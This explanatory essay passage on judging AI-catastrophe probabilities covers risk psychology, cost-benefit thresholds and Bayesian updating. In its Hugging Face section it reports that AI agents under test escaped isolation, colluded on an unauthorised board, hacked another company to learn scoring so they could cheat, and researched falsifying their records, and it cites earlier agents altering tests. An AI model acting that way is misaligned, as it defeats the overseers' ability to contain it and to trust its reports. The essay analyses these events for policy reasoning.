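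Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Students given a plain description offered a median of $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $25 to remove a risk of 1 in a million. Students told that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful offered a median of $100 for the larger risk and $200 for the smaller one. Some of the groups had fewer than 20 people, so the reversal is probably noise. But the students who read the vivid description showed no sign of taking the tenfold difference in risk into account.

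Anger, like fear, can make people less sensitive to probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe a study by Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman (1998) in which people responded identically to risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million from nuclear waste, which somebody else had created. The difference in probability did affect responses to radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. AI is more like nuclear waste, since companies create the risk and other people bear it. A public angry at those companies may therefore respond in much the same way to a 1% and a 10% chance of catastrophe.

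Low probabilities are also hard to judge even when emotion isn't involved, because few people know what 1 in 100,000 is like. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant. According to Sunstein, the average premium people would pay was the same for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one figure. People could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones only when they had fairly rich context, including other risks on the same probability scale, such as the risk of dying in a car accident.

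A list of familiar risks might therefore help a legislator see that 0.38% and 5% are very different. But a list of rare events also preceded the enormous drop in college graduates' estimates of extinction risk, and may have caused it. Comparisons are safer for explaining an existing estimate than for collecting new ones. The choice of comparisons still needs care, because 0.38% looks huge next to the chance of being killed by lightning but negligible next to a coin toss.

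### Reading about a rare event and living without one

Whether people give a rare loss too much weight or too little also depends on how they learned about it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa choices such as losing 3 points for certain or taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Half the students read a description of the options. The others sampled each option's outcomes by pressing its button as often as they liked, then made one choice for real money.

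In this problem, 64% of the students who read the description accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled. Across six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. The readers chose as if rare events were more likely than they were, and the samplers as if they were less likely.

The main reason is that the samplers often hadn't seen the rare event. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times per problem, and in a sample that small, a rare outcome tends to appear too seldom or not at all. Twelve students saw the 32-point loss less often than its probability implied, and all twelve gambled. Of the 13 who saw it at least that often, six gambled. Choices also depended more on recent outcomes than on earlier ones, and the most recent outcomes seldom include a rare event.

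Later studies found a smaller gap. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and it nearly disappeared when both options were risky.

Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a doctor and a parent who disagree about a vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Both can look up the figure, but the doctor has vaccinated many children and has probably never seen the vaccine cause a seizure. An engineer who has worked with AI every day for years is like the doctor, and a legislator who has just read a briefing is like the parent.

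The doctor's experience is at least a sample of the right kind. Nobody's experience can include human extinction, so the engineer's uneventful years would look much the same whether the risk was 0.1% or 10%, and they are a poor reason to override an estimate. But in the meta-analysis, the difference between readers and samplers almost disappeared when no option was safe. A legislator choosing between fast AI development and strict limits has no safe option, so the difference may matter less in real policy than the Haifa experiment suggests.

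### How bad people think extinction would be

People also respond weakly to the size of a loss. They can picture one victim or a few, but eight billion deaths don't feel 8,000 times worse than a million. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before reducing the risk became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Another group first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and their median for humanity was 9.5%. Considering the city first roughly halved the median, but it should fall much further if deaths are what count. Someone who requires a 50% chance for the city should then require only about 0.006% for humanity.

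*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) studied how much worse people consider extinction than a catastrophe that humanity survives. It adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly all participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The study then asked which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to 100%. It counted people who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

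| What participants considered | UK public | US public |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes, with no prompt | 23% | 19% |
| The same outcomes for zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People becoming sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| The original outcomes, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| The original outcomes, with a very long and happy future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

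Most people thought the difference between nobody dying and 80% of people dying was greater than the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying. If only deaths matter, they were right, since the first 80% is over six billion people and the remaining 20% is under two billion. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater because extinction also prevents future generations from existing.

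Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term unless something brings it to mind. The results for zebras and sterilisation support this, because both cases involve less suffering for human victims, although the sterilisation result in the US could have been due to chance. The result for the reminder is weaker evidence, because participants were told that extinction would leave "no future for humanity", which may have hinted at the answer the researchers expected.

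Schubert and colleagues also surveyed a small group of people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. With no prompt, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad. An expert from this group and an ordinary legislator could agree that the chance of extinction is 5% and still disagree greatly about how much to spend on preventing it.

Coleman and colleagues found that most people care about extinction but don't put it first. In their first US survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and the median probability required to make it the top priority was 30%. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. Another group of Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

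These priorities were hard to shift. The people who had first considered the city were no keener than others to move resources from current problems to extinction. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences, and then had to apply this to extinction. Their priorities were the same as an untrained group's, although their median estimate of the probability of extinction was lower (5% compared with 12%).

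This doesn't prove that people are being irrational. A government that builds a hospital knows roughly what it will get. To compare that with preventing extinction, people need to know how much the spending would reduce the risk, and the survey questions didn't include that information.

### When a measure is worth its cost

Suppose a measure costs C and reduces the probability p of a loss L by a fraction r. On average it saves p × r × L, so it is worthwhile when:

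p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the lowest probability that justifies the measure, C / (r × L). If the loss is 100 units and the measure costs 0.1 units and reduces the risk by 20%, the threshold is 0.1 / (0.2 × 100), or 0.5%.

| Probability of the loss | Average saving | Worth a cost of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.076 | No |
| 2% | 0.4 | Yes |
| 3% | 0.6 | Yes |
| 17% | 3.4 | Yes |

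A reader commenting on Hanania's essay thought that 2% and 17% chances of extinction called for very similar policies. For this measure they do, because both are above the 0.5% threshold. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts, at 0.38% and 3%, disagreed by a similar factor, but their estimates are on opposite sides of the threshold. A minister only has to resolve the expert disagreements that would change the decision.

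Whether a disagreement about the risk changes the decision depends on how much the measure would reduce that risk. If it reduced the risk by 2% instead of 20%, the threshold for adopting it would be 5%. Estimates of 2% and 17% would then lead to different decisions, while estimates of 0.38% and 3% would both lead to rejecting it.

The measure in this example is also very expensive. If the loss is the death of eight billion people, a cost of 0.1 is equivalent to eight million deaths. A measure with a hundredth of that cost would be worthwhile even at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and even if it reduced the risk by only 1%, so their estimate is not a reason to reject inexpensive precautions.

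The arithmetic is easy, but its inputs are hard to find. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2001) warns that high-stakes, low-probability choices are very hard to get right, even for people who use formal methods.

#### The change matters more than the level

Most arguments about AI catastrophe are about its probability, p. A policy that removes a fraction r of that risk lowers it by p × r percentage points. Halving a 1% risk removes half a point. Reducing a 50% risk to 49.9% removes a tenth of a point, so it does a fifth as much good, even though the initial risk is 50 times greater.

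A pessimist can therefore have less reason than an optimist to support a given measure. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 90%, thinks controlling a superintelligence is close to impossible, and expects a research programme to reduce the risk by a thousandth, or 0.09 percentage points. A second expert puts the risk at 5% and expects the programme to reduce it by a fifth, or one percentage point. A legislator who asked only for their p(doom)s would probably guess wrongly which one wanted to fund the programme.

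In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reasons from a change in probability. Gowers, who is on the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety, argues that if these mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, but if it means a thousandth of a 10% risk, the expected number is about 800,000. An adviser can prevent this confusion by giving the risk both with and without the proposed measure.

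Estimates of r are much scarcer than estimates of p, and officials, like the public, can overlook how much a programme would reduce the risk. The reduction can even be negative, for example if a badly designed law drives research to a country with fewer safeguards.

### Can a huge loss justify anything?

Because the formula multiplies by L, a large enough loss can make almost any measure look worthwhile. Schubert and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the future could contain at least 10^16 human lives. A measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save ten million lives on average. But nobody can distinguish an effect of one in a billion from no effect, so anyone seeking money could make up a tiny probability and rely on the huge loss to justify the request. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an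 unarmed stranger talks Blaise Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

Defenders of the calculation can reply that the published probabilities of AI catastrophe aren't tiny. Governments routinely act on risks well below 0.38%, and the example above counted only people alive today. I think this answers the objection for p, but it doesn't answer it for r, because a particular law might change the risk by one part in a million or not at all, and its supporters may have no way to tell which.

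People can also invent probabilities to argue for or against the same law. A made-up chance that the law prevents extinction is no better supported than a made-up chance that it causes extinction by giving a reckless developer the lead. Without evidence that one is more likely, the two cancel out. A minister should therefore ask why a measure would reduce the risk at all before asking by how much.

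Another response is to ignore every probability below some cut-off. This answers the mugger's argument, but anyone who does it makes the same mistake as the people who wouldn't wear seat belts. Someone could also divide a 1% risk into a thousand separate causes, each too unlikely to count, and end up ignoring all of it.

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Sunstein suggests that people who can't assign probabilities might do well to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. That rule is little help if every option could lead to extinction, since the worst cases are then equally bad.

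None of these replies fully solves the philosophical problem, but a minister can work around it by counting only living people and using a cautious value of r. The objection doesn't affect a measure that is still worthwhile on those terms. If the measure is worthwhile only when 10^16 future people are added, its supporters should say that their case depends on a contested view about how much future lives count.

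### The plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing

Campaigners and journalists often compare AI to a dangerous plane. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe.

The comparison with flying shows why a 10% risk of disaster is large even though the disaster probably won't happen. Passengers accept flying because fatal accidents happen on far fewer than one flight in a million. The comparison also puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to sell the product, as people normally do. It is too mild in one respect, because passengers can decide not to board, whereas everyone on Earth is exposed to AI.

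The two 10% figures rest on different kinds of evidence, however. Engineers can test components and count accidents, so a 10% crash rate would describe a known fault in the aircraft, whereas the figure for AI is a judgement that research could change a lot. This is a reason to investigate before going ahead, as a sensible airline would with a new aircraft.

The comparison also leaves out C and r. A passenger who stays on the ground misses a trip but avoids the risk completely. Halting AI development could delay medical advances, and a halt in one country might reduce the risk only slightly if others continued. People would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing if the airport was on fire. Those who think a rival's AI would be more dangerous than their own believe they are in roughly that position, so the plane comparison gives them no reason to change their minds.

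The airplane comparison also doesn't help anyone choose between estimates. Most passengers would refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, and they would also refuse at 0.1%. Because the comparison is about as persuasive at either figure, a legislator who finds it convincing has learned very little about whether the true risk of AI catastrophe is 10% or 0.1%.

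## Single cases and real incidents beside an overall estimate

Officials often hear an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe together with a real incident. In September 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, and a few paragraphs later described how 700 AI agents had hacked into another company that summer. The break-in makes the estimate feel more believable, but whether it is evidence for the estimate depends on how likely such a break-in would be even if AI never caused a catastrophe.

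### Updating on one incident

By Bayes' theorem, an incident multiplies the odds of catastrophe by a likelihood ratio, here its probability in worlds heading for catastrophe divided by its probability in other worlds:

odds after the incident = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A 5% probability of catastrophe is odds of 1 to 19. If an incident is twice as probable in worlds heading for catastrophe as in other worlds, the odds become 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%. If it is only 1.2 times as probable, the odds become 1.2 to 19 and the probability 5.9%. These ratios are illustrative. Nobody has measured one for an AI incident, so people have to judge it, much as they judged the original 5%.

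Suppose that 50 of 1,000 possible worlds are heading for catastrophe, and that the incident happens in 40 of those 50 and in 380 of the other 950. An official who learns that it has happened is in one of 420 worlds, of which 40, or 9.5%, are heading for catastrophe. The incident therefore raises the probability of catastrophe only from 5% to 9.5%, even though it happens in 80% of the worlds heading for catastrophe.

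| Likelihood ratio (invented) | Starting from 0.38% | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19% | 2.6% | 11% |
| 1.2 | 0.46% | 5.9% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 34% | 71% |

A forecaster who starts at 0.38% and considers the incident very strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10, ends at 3.7%. That is lower than the starting estimate of someone who began at 5%, so two people can agree on how strong the evidence from an incident is and still disagree about the risk.

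People often ask only whether they would expect an incident if AI were dangerous, and not how likely it would be if AI were safe. If an incident is certain in the first case but would also happen in five out of six safe worlds, the likelihood ratio is 1.2 and the estimate should hardly move.

The rule also applies when nothing happens. In the example, an official who saw no incident would be in one of the other 580 worlds, and only 10 of those, or 1.7%, are heading for catastrophe. Anyone who would raise their estimate after a break-in should be willing to lower it, at least slightly, after a year without one.

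An official can easily count one incident several times. Three alarming details, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise an estimate from 5% to 30% if they were independent, but details of the same incident usually share a cause. Dates matter too, because an estimate made after an incident probably already takes it into account. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 5% dates from May and June 2026 and the AI researchers' 10% from December 2024, so an official can update either figure on a break-in that happened in July. Hubinger's estimate and the 12.3% from four language models that could search the web both date from September, so raising them because of the break-in would probably count it twice.

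### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research later spent six days at the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

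#### The case for weak evidence

The Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence of a coming catastrophe if the test conditions explain it. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, relaxed their safeguards and failed to contain them, and agents might break out under those conditions whether or not a catastrophe is likely. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face*, the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley blames the people who designed the test and underestimated the model. An outside researcher told Scientific American that the test appeared "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored".

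Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, goes further in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, arguing that basic engineering would have prevented the incident and that talk of autonomous models benefits OpenAI by excusing the company and advertising its product. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), does call the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

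Even if Khlaaf is right, the incident's likelihood ratio isn't necessarily 1. Khlaaf's explanation makes the incident weaker evidence about what AI agents are like, but stronger evidence about the companies that build them. Companies that skip basic precautions when testing powerful systems are probably more common in worlds heading for catastrophe than in safe ones.

#### The case for strong evidence

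In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, emphasises behaviour that is harder to explain by the test's poor isolation. Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, but hundreds had worked together, and some had risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Agents had also researched ways to falsify the records of what they had done. In the publicly known cases of cheating from six months earlier, one agent had typically altered a test or opened a file it shouldn't have seen.

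Cotra writes that, compared with those cases, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is a judgement of how far AI behaviour has moved towards a takeover, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a 50% probability of one.

#### Why informed people disagree

Suppose two people each start with a 5% estimate of catastrophe. One describes the evidence as "agents told to hack broke out of a weak test environment", and gives that a probability of 90% in worlds headed for catastrophe and 80% in safe ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, which raises the estimate to 5.6%. The other describes it as "hundreds of agents cooperated against their instructions and tried to falsify records", and gives that probabilities of 30% and 10%. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the estimate to 13.6%. These probabilities are invented, but both descriptions are accurate.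 The more detailed one is the better basis for an update, provided the person doesn't choose only the alarming details.

How much an incident changes someone's estimate also depends on what they expected beforehand. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander argues that the break-in was a textbook case of misaligned AI but not conceptually new. AI systems had cheated on tests for years and had recently become excellent hackers, so Alexander had already accounted for something of the kind. Someone who was already confident that such incidents would happen can consider this one very serious and barely change their estimate, while a sceptic who had dismissed the possibility as science fiction has more to revise.

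For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them. The worried group said they would become less worried if years passed without such demonstrations.

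They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Since they expected so small an effect from a question chosen for this purpose, it would be surprising if the Hugging Face break-in brought most experts into agreement.

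#### The response to an incident

An incident can also lower an estimate. In Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen writes that the break-in came sooner and was more dramatic than expected, which is a reason to worry more. He also gives two reasons to worry less. A less advanced Chinese system seems to have defended Hugging Face well enough, and apparently nobody was harmed. Cowen concludes that these points alone aren't enough to tell whether to worry more or less.

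The lack of harm is probably the weakest of the three, because early incidents would tend to be harmless even in worlds headed for catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, quoted by Scientific American, thinks OpenAI was lucky that the agents attacked another AI company. To the extent that luck prevented the harm, its absence is weak evidence about how the next incident will go.

People may also respond to an incident in ways that reduce the risk. *My p(doom) is 17.42%*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the attention that companies and officials paid to recent incidents as a reason for some optimism, since it had seemed possible that no warning would come in time. In the 2023 study, three of the worried participants similarly lowered their estimates because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. A legislator should consider the two effects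 separately, because the break-in may show that the risk was higher than people had thought, while a good law passed in response makes the risk lower than it would have been.

### Base-rate neglect

A base rate is how common something is in a whole population. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told one group of people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that they had interviewed 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same personality sketches and judged how likely each person described was to be an engineer. The average answer was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. By Bayes' theorem, if 50% was right for a sketch in the first group, the second group should have said 84%.

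When people had no sketch, they used the proportions correctly. When they had a deliberately uninformative sketch, they estimated about 50%, whatever the proportions. Information about a case can therefore lead people to ignore a base rate even when the information is worthless.

Medical training doesn't prevent this mistake. Casscells and colleagues (1978) asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test wrongly gives 5% of healthy people a positive result. Almost half answered 95%. The right answer is about 2%, because in every 1,000 people the 50 or so false positives far outnumber the one real case. Someone who hears about the break-in and concludes that catastrophe is now probable makes the same kind of mistake, because they forget how many safe worlds could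 also produce a break-in.

People seem to use a base rate more readily when it suggests a cause. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a taxi in an accident was blue, in a city where 85% of taxis are green and the rest are blue. People typically put the chance that the taxi was blue at 80%, but the correct answer is 41%. When the problem said instead that green taxis were involved in 85% of accidents, which suggests that their drivers are careless, the typical answer fell to 60%. An adviser who explains why experts think a catastrophe unlikely may therefore do more to help decision-makers keep the 5% in mind than one who only repeats the number.

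People can also make the opposite error and react too little to evidence. Ward Edwards (1968) described experiments in which people drew poker chips from one of two bags, one mostly red and the other mostly blue. When the chips drawn made the red bag 97% likely, people typically put it at 70–80%. Dry, repetitive evidence tends to move people too little. This may apply to a long series of safety tests that nobody writes about, but not to a break-in by hundreds of AI agents.

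### Stories against statistics

The taxi and engineer problems test reasoning, while other experiments compare how far a story and a statistic persuade people. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers. Anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for example because a threat was severe, concerned health or affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when engagement was low, as with mild threats or ones that affected other people.

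AI catastrophe could belong in either group. The threat is as severe as any could be and would affect everyone, but a legislator may feel very little about a forecast for 2100. An incident could move it from one group to the other. The title of one forum post about the break-in, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, describes that change in a person who already knew the arguments.

People also remember stories longer than statistics. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) gave people information about things like a restaurant, either as a count of good and bad reviews or as one reviewer's experience. A day later, the statistics' effect on beliefs had faded by 73% and the stories' by 32%. A committee that hears an estimate and an incident on the same day and votes a week later may act mostly on the incident.

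Stories can keep their influence even when they are false. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that false stories took people further from the rational answer than false numbers did, yet left them more confident in their beliefs. The effect also seemed to appear among people who said the story hadn't influenced them. This is a problem for incidents because early accounts are often wrong. In July, commentators believed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The August investigation found that most were looking for information about the scoring. Its conclusions could change too, since the investigators relied heavily on error-prone AI systems to read the records.

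#### One victim or many

The best-known evidence for the power of a single case is weaker than it once appeared. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave people $5 and let them donate some of it to charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average to $1.43. Psychologists call the preference for one known person the identifiable victim effect.

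Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 results and found a tiny average effect, with a correlation of 0.05. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated parts of the 2007 study with about 1,000 people and found no effect. Their participants made imaginary donations, unlike those in the 2007 study, but the replication was much larger. Majumder and colleagues also failed to reproduce a related finding by Kogut and Ritov, that one identified child attracts more help than a group of identified children. An adviser shouldn't assume that putting a name and a face to a risk will change a minister's mind.

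### Policy briefs built on data or on a story

Few of these experiments involved people in power. In *Communicating Evidence-Based Information on Cancer Prevention to State-Level Policy Makers*, Brownson and colleagues (2011) sent briefs about breast cancer screening to legislators, their staff and officials in US state governments. Each person received one of four versions, which focused on either data or a story and gave either state or local figures. All three groups found the briefs understandable and credible, with average ratings between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5.

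When asked which version they would use, legislators preferred the data brief with state figures, while legislative staff preferred the story brief with state figures. This is the reverse of the stereotype that politicians want anecdotes and their advisers want numbers. But only 291 people replied, 35% of those contacted, an average of about 24 for each combination of group and brief, so the pattern could easily be partly due to chance.

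A later trial found no such differences. *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* gave 331 local officials in the United States one of four briefs about obesity, including one built on a narrative and one that also emphasised risk. No version did significantly better than the others, and 42% of the officials said they were likely to use the brief they had read. Their view of local data mattered more than the version they read. In the statistical model used, officials who considered local data important were over seven times as likely to say they would probably use the brief.

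Both trials measured what officials said they would do, not what they did. Both also concerned familiar health problems for which local figures exist. No state has local figures for AI catastrophe, so an adviser who wants to satisfy this preference may be tempted to substitute a nearby incident.

### The swine flu decision of 1976

In January 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, refused to go to hospital with a respiratory illness, went on an overnight hike and died. Laboratory tests found swine flu in the soldier and three other recruits. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs how these four cases led the US government to try to vaccinate the whole population.

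Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 20 million people worldwide and 500,000 in the United States. After further tests at Fort Dix, investigators identified 13 men who had fallen ill with swine flu and estimated that up to 500 had been infected. The experts who advised the government were worried by one death in about a dozen cases, but if 500 men were infected, the death rate was only 0.2%. Investigators also looked for the virus elsewhere in New Jersey, in other army camps and abroad, and found no other spread between people. That finding should have lowered the estimates somewhat, because a virus about to cause a pandemic would probably have been harder to confine to one camp.

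#### The probabilities nobody passed on

When the experts met on 10 March, most privately thought the chance of a pandemic was between 2% and 20%, as they later told Neustadt and Fineberg. They didn't compare figures at the meeting, because these were personal judgements and not scientific facts. They agreed only that a pandemic was possible. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, wrote a memo that called a pandemic "a strong possibility" and mentioned 1918 near the top.

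The memo reached David Mathews, the health secretary, on 15 March. At a staff meeting about the virus that morning, people had ended up telling family stories of 1918. Mathews asked what the probability was, and an official answered, "Unknown." Mathews took this to mean that it was at least greater than zero, and thought that no government could later defend having done nothing. The same day, he wrote to the budget director that "this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976".

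That sentence merged two uncertain events, that the virus would spread and that it would be as deadly as in 1918. Almost none of the experts expected the second. Mathews's note gave no probability. If the virus had a 2% chance of spreading, and a 2% chance of being that deadly if it spread, the chance of both was 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. If each chance was 20%, the chance of both was 4%.

President Gerald Ford also heard that the probability was unknown. Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, declined to give a figure, except once when he said "one to 99", a percentage range that excludes almost nothing. To find out whether the experts disagreed, Ford asked a room of them on 24 March to raise their hands if they supported the programme, and they all did. He then offered to hear any doubts in private, but nobody came, though one of those present later regretted keeping quiet.

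#### Whether a number would have helped

Mathews was right that a low probability can justify action. Even a 1 in 2,500 chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 400 lives, and the programme was to cost $135 million. A figure of 2–20% might therefore not have stopped Ford from ordering vaccine.

A probability estimate would have been more useful for the next decision, whether to vaccinate people or stockpile the vaccine. At the March meeting, Russell Alexander, one of the experts, asked what evidence would make the government stop and stockpile, and nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling on the reasonable grounds that air travel could spread flu faster than clinics could respond. But if the experts had stated their probabilities, they could also have said how much another month without cases should lower them, and at what point the risk of a side effect would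 outweigh the risk of flu.

Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. The government suspended it on 16 December because of evidence linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis. The pandemic never came, but this doesn't prove that most of the experts' private estimates were wrong, since with a 2–20% chance of a pandemic, the most likely result was that none would occur. The mistake was to rely on a memory of 1918 instead of those estimates, and then to leave no way of revising the plan.

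### What a case can tell that a statistic can't

A defender of case-based judgement could object that all this dismisses the case as a distraction from the statistic. Statistics leave out almost everything about a situation, sometimes including the decisive fact. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that correctly predicts when a certain professor will go to the cinema, but which anyone should ignore on learning that the professor has just broken a leg.

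This follows from Bayes' theorem. A broken leg is so much more probable among people who stay at home that its likelihood ratio overwhelms the prediction. If an AI incident were a thousand times as probable in worlds heading for catastrophe as in other worlds, it would raise an estimate of 5% to 98%, and keeping the 5% estimate would be a serious error. The theorem doesn't favour statistics over cases, but applying it to a case requires people to ask how often the same case would turn up if they were wrong.

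The objection is stronger for AI than for the engineer and taxi problems. Those had base rates from counted people and vehicles, whereas the 5% comes from judgements that may have overlooked something an incident reveals. One real case can also refute a claim that something is impossible. Anyone who was certain that isolated AI agents would never organise themselves against their instructions should have abandoned that belief in August 2026, regardless of the survey results. But one case doesn't show how often something will happen, or that it leads to mass death. News reports tend to select dramatic cases and rarely cover tests in which agents followed their instructions.

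Cases are often more useful for deciding what to do than for estimating the risk. A regulator can learn which safeguard failed from an investigation, but not from a median estimate. A minister who reads about the break-in might barely change the 5% estimate but still have good reason to require companies to isolate their agents properly during hacking tests.

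## Imagined scenarios and their probability

A scenario is a sequence of imagined events leading to an outcome, such as a story in which AI agents escape from a laboratory, secretly gather money and computing power, and release a virus that kills everyone. Imagined events can't count as evidence, unlike real ones such as the break-in at Hugging Face. A scenario can still give readers a good reason to change their minds, for example by pointing out a danger they had overlooked.

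A scenario is only one path to its outcome, so it can't be more probable than the outcome. People often judge a detailed scenario to be more probable anyway.

### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants, most of them professional analysts (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

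The conjunction fallacy is judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, such as an invasion and a break in diplomatic relations rather than just a break. Tversky and Kahneman explain that a sudden break seems to have no cause, while an invasion gives a reason for it. People naturally ask how likely a break would be *after* an invasion. That probability is fairly high, which raises their estimate that both will happen.

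The gap between the two groups' estimates is partly defensible, because nobody saw both versions and those who read about Poland may have learned of a possibility that the others hadn't considered. If so, the first group's estimate was too low, and a briefing that mentioned Poland would still have more than tripled the figure. People can also judge the more detailed event more likely when they see both statements. In another test, 58% of 115 students said a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack.

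Adding a motive can also make a scenario seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The share was 50% when the statement added that he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". Similarly, "an AI kills everyone to avoid being switched off" may well sound more likely than "an AI kills everyone", although the first statement excludes every case where the AI has a different motive.

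People make this error less often when asked for numbers of cases instead of percentages. In a version of the heart attack problem, 65% of students gave the narrower group the higher figure when Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that many such biases disappear when questions are put this way, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. An adviser could ask a minister to imagine 100 worlds and estimate first how many end with AI killing everyone, and then how many of those match the scenario.

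### Long chains and many paths

If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

Every step is likely, but the whole story probably won't happen. This is why a plausible scenario can deserve a low probability.

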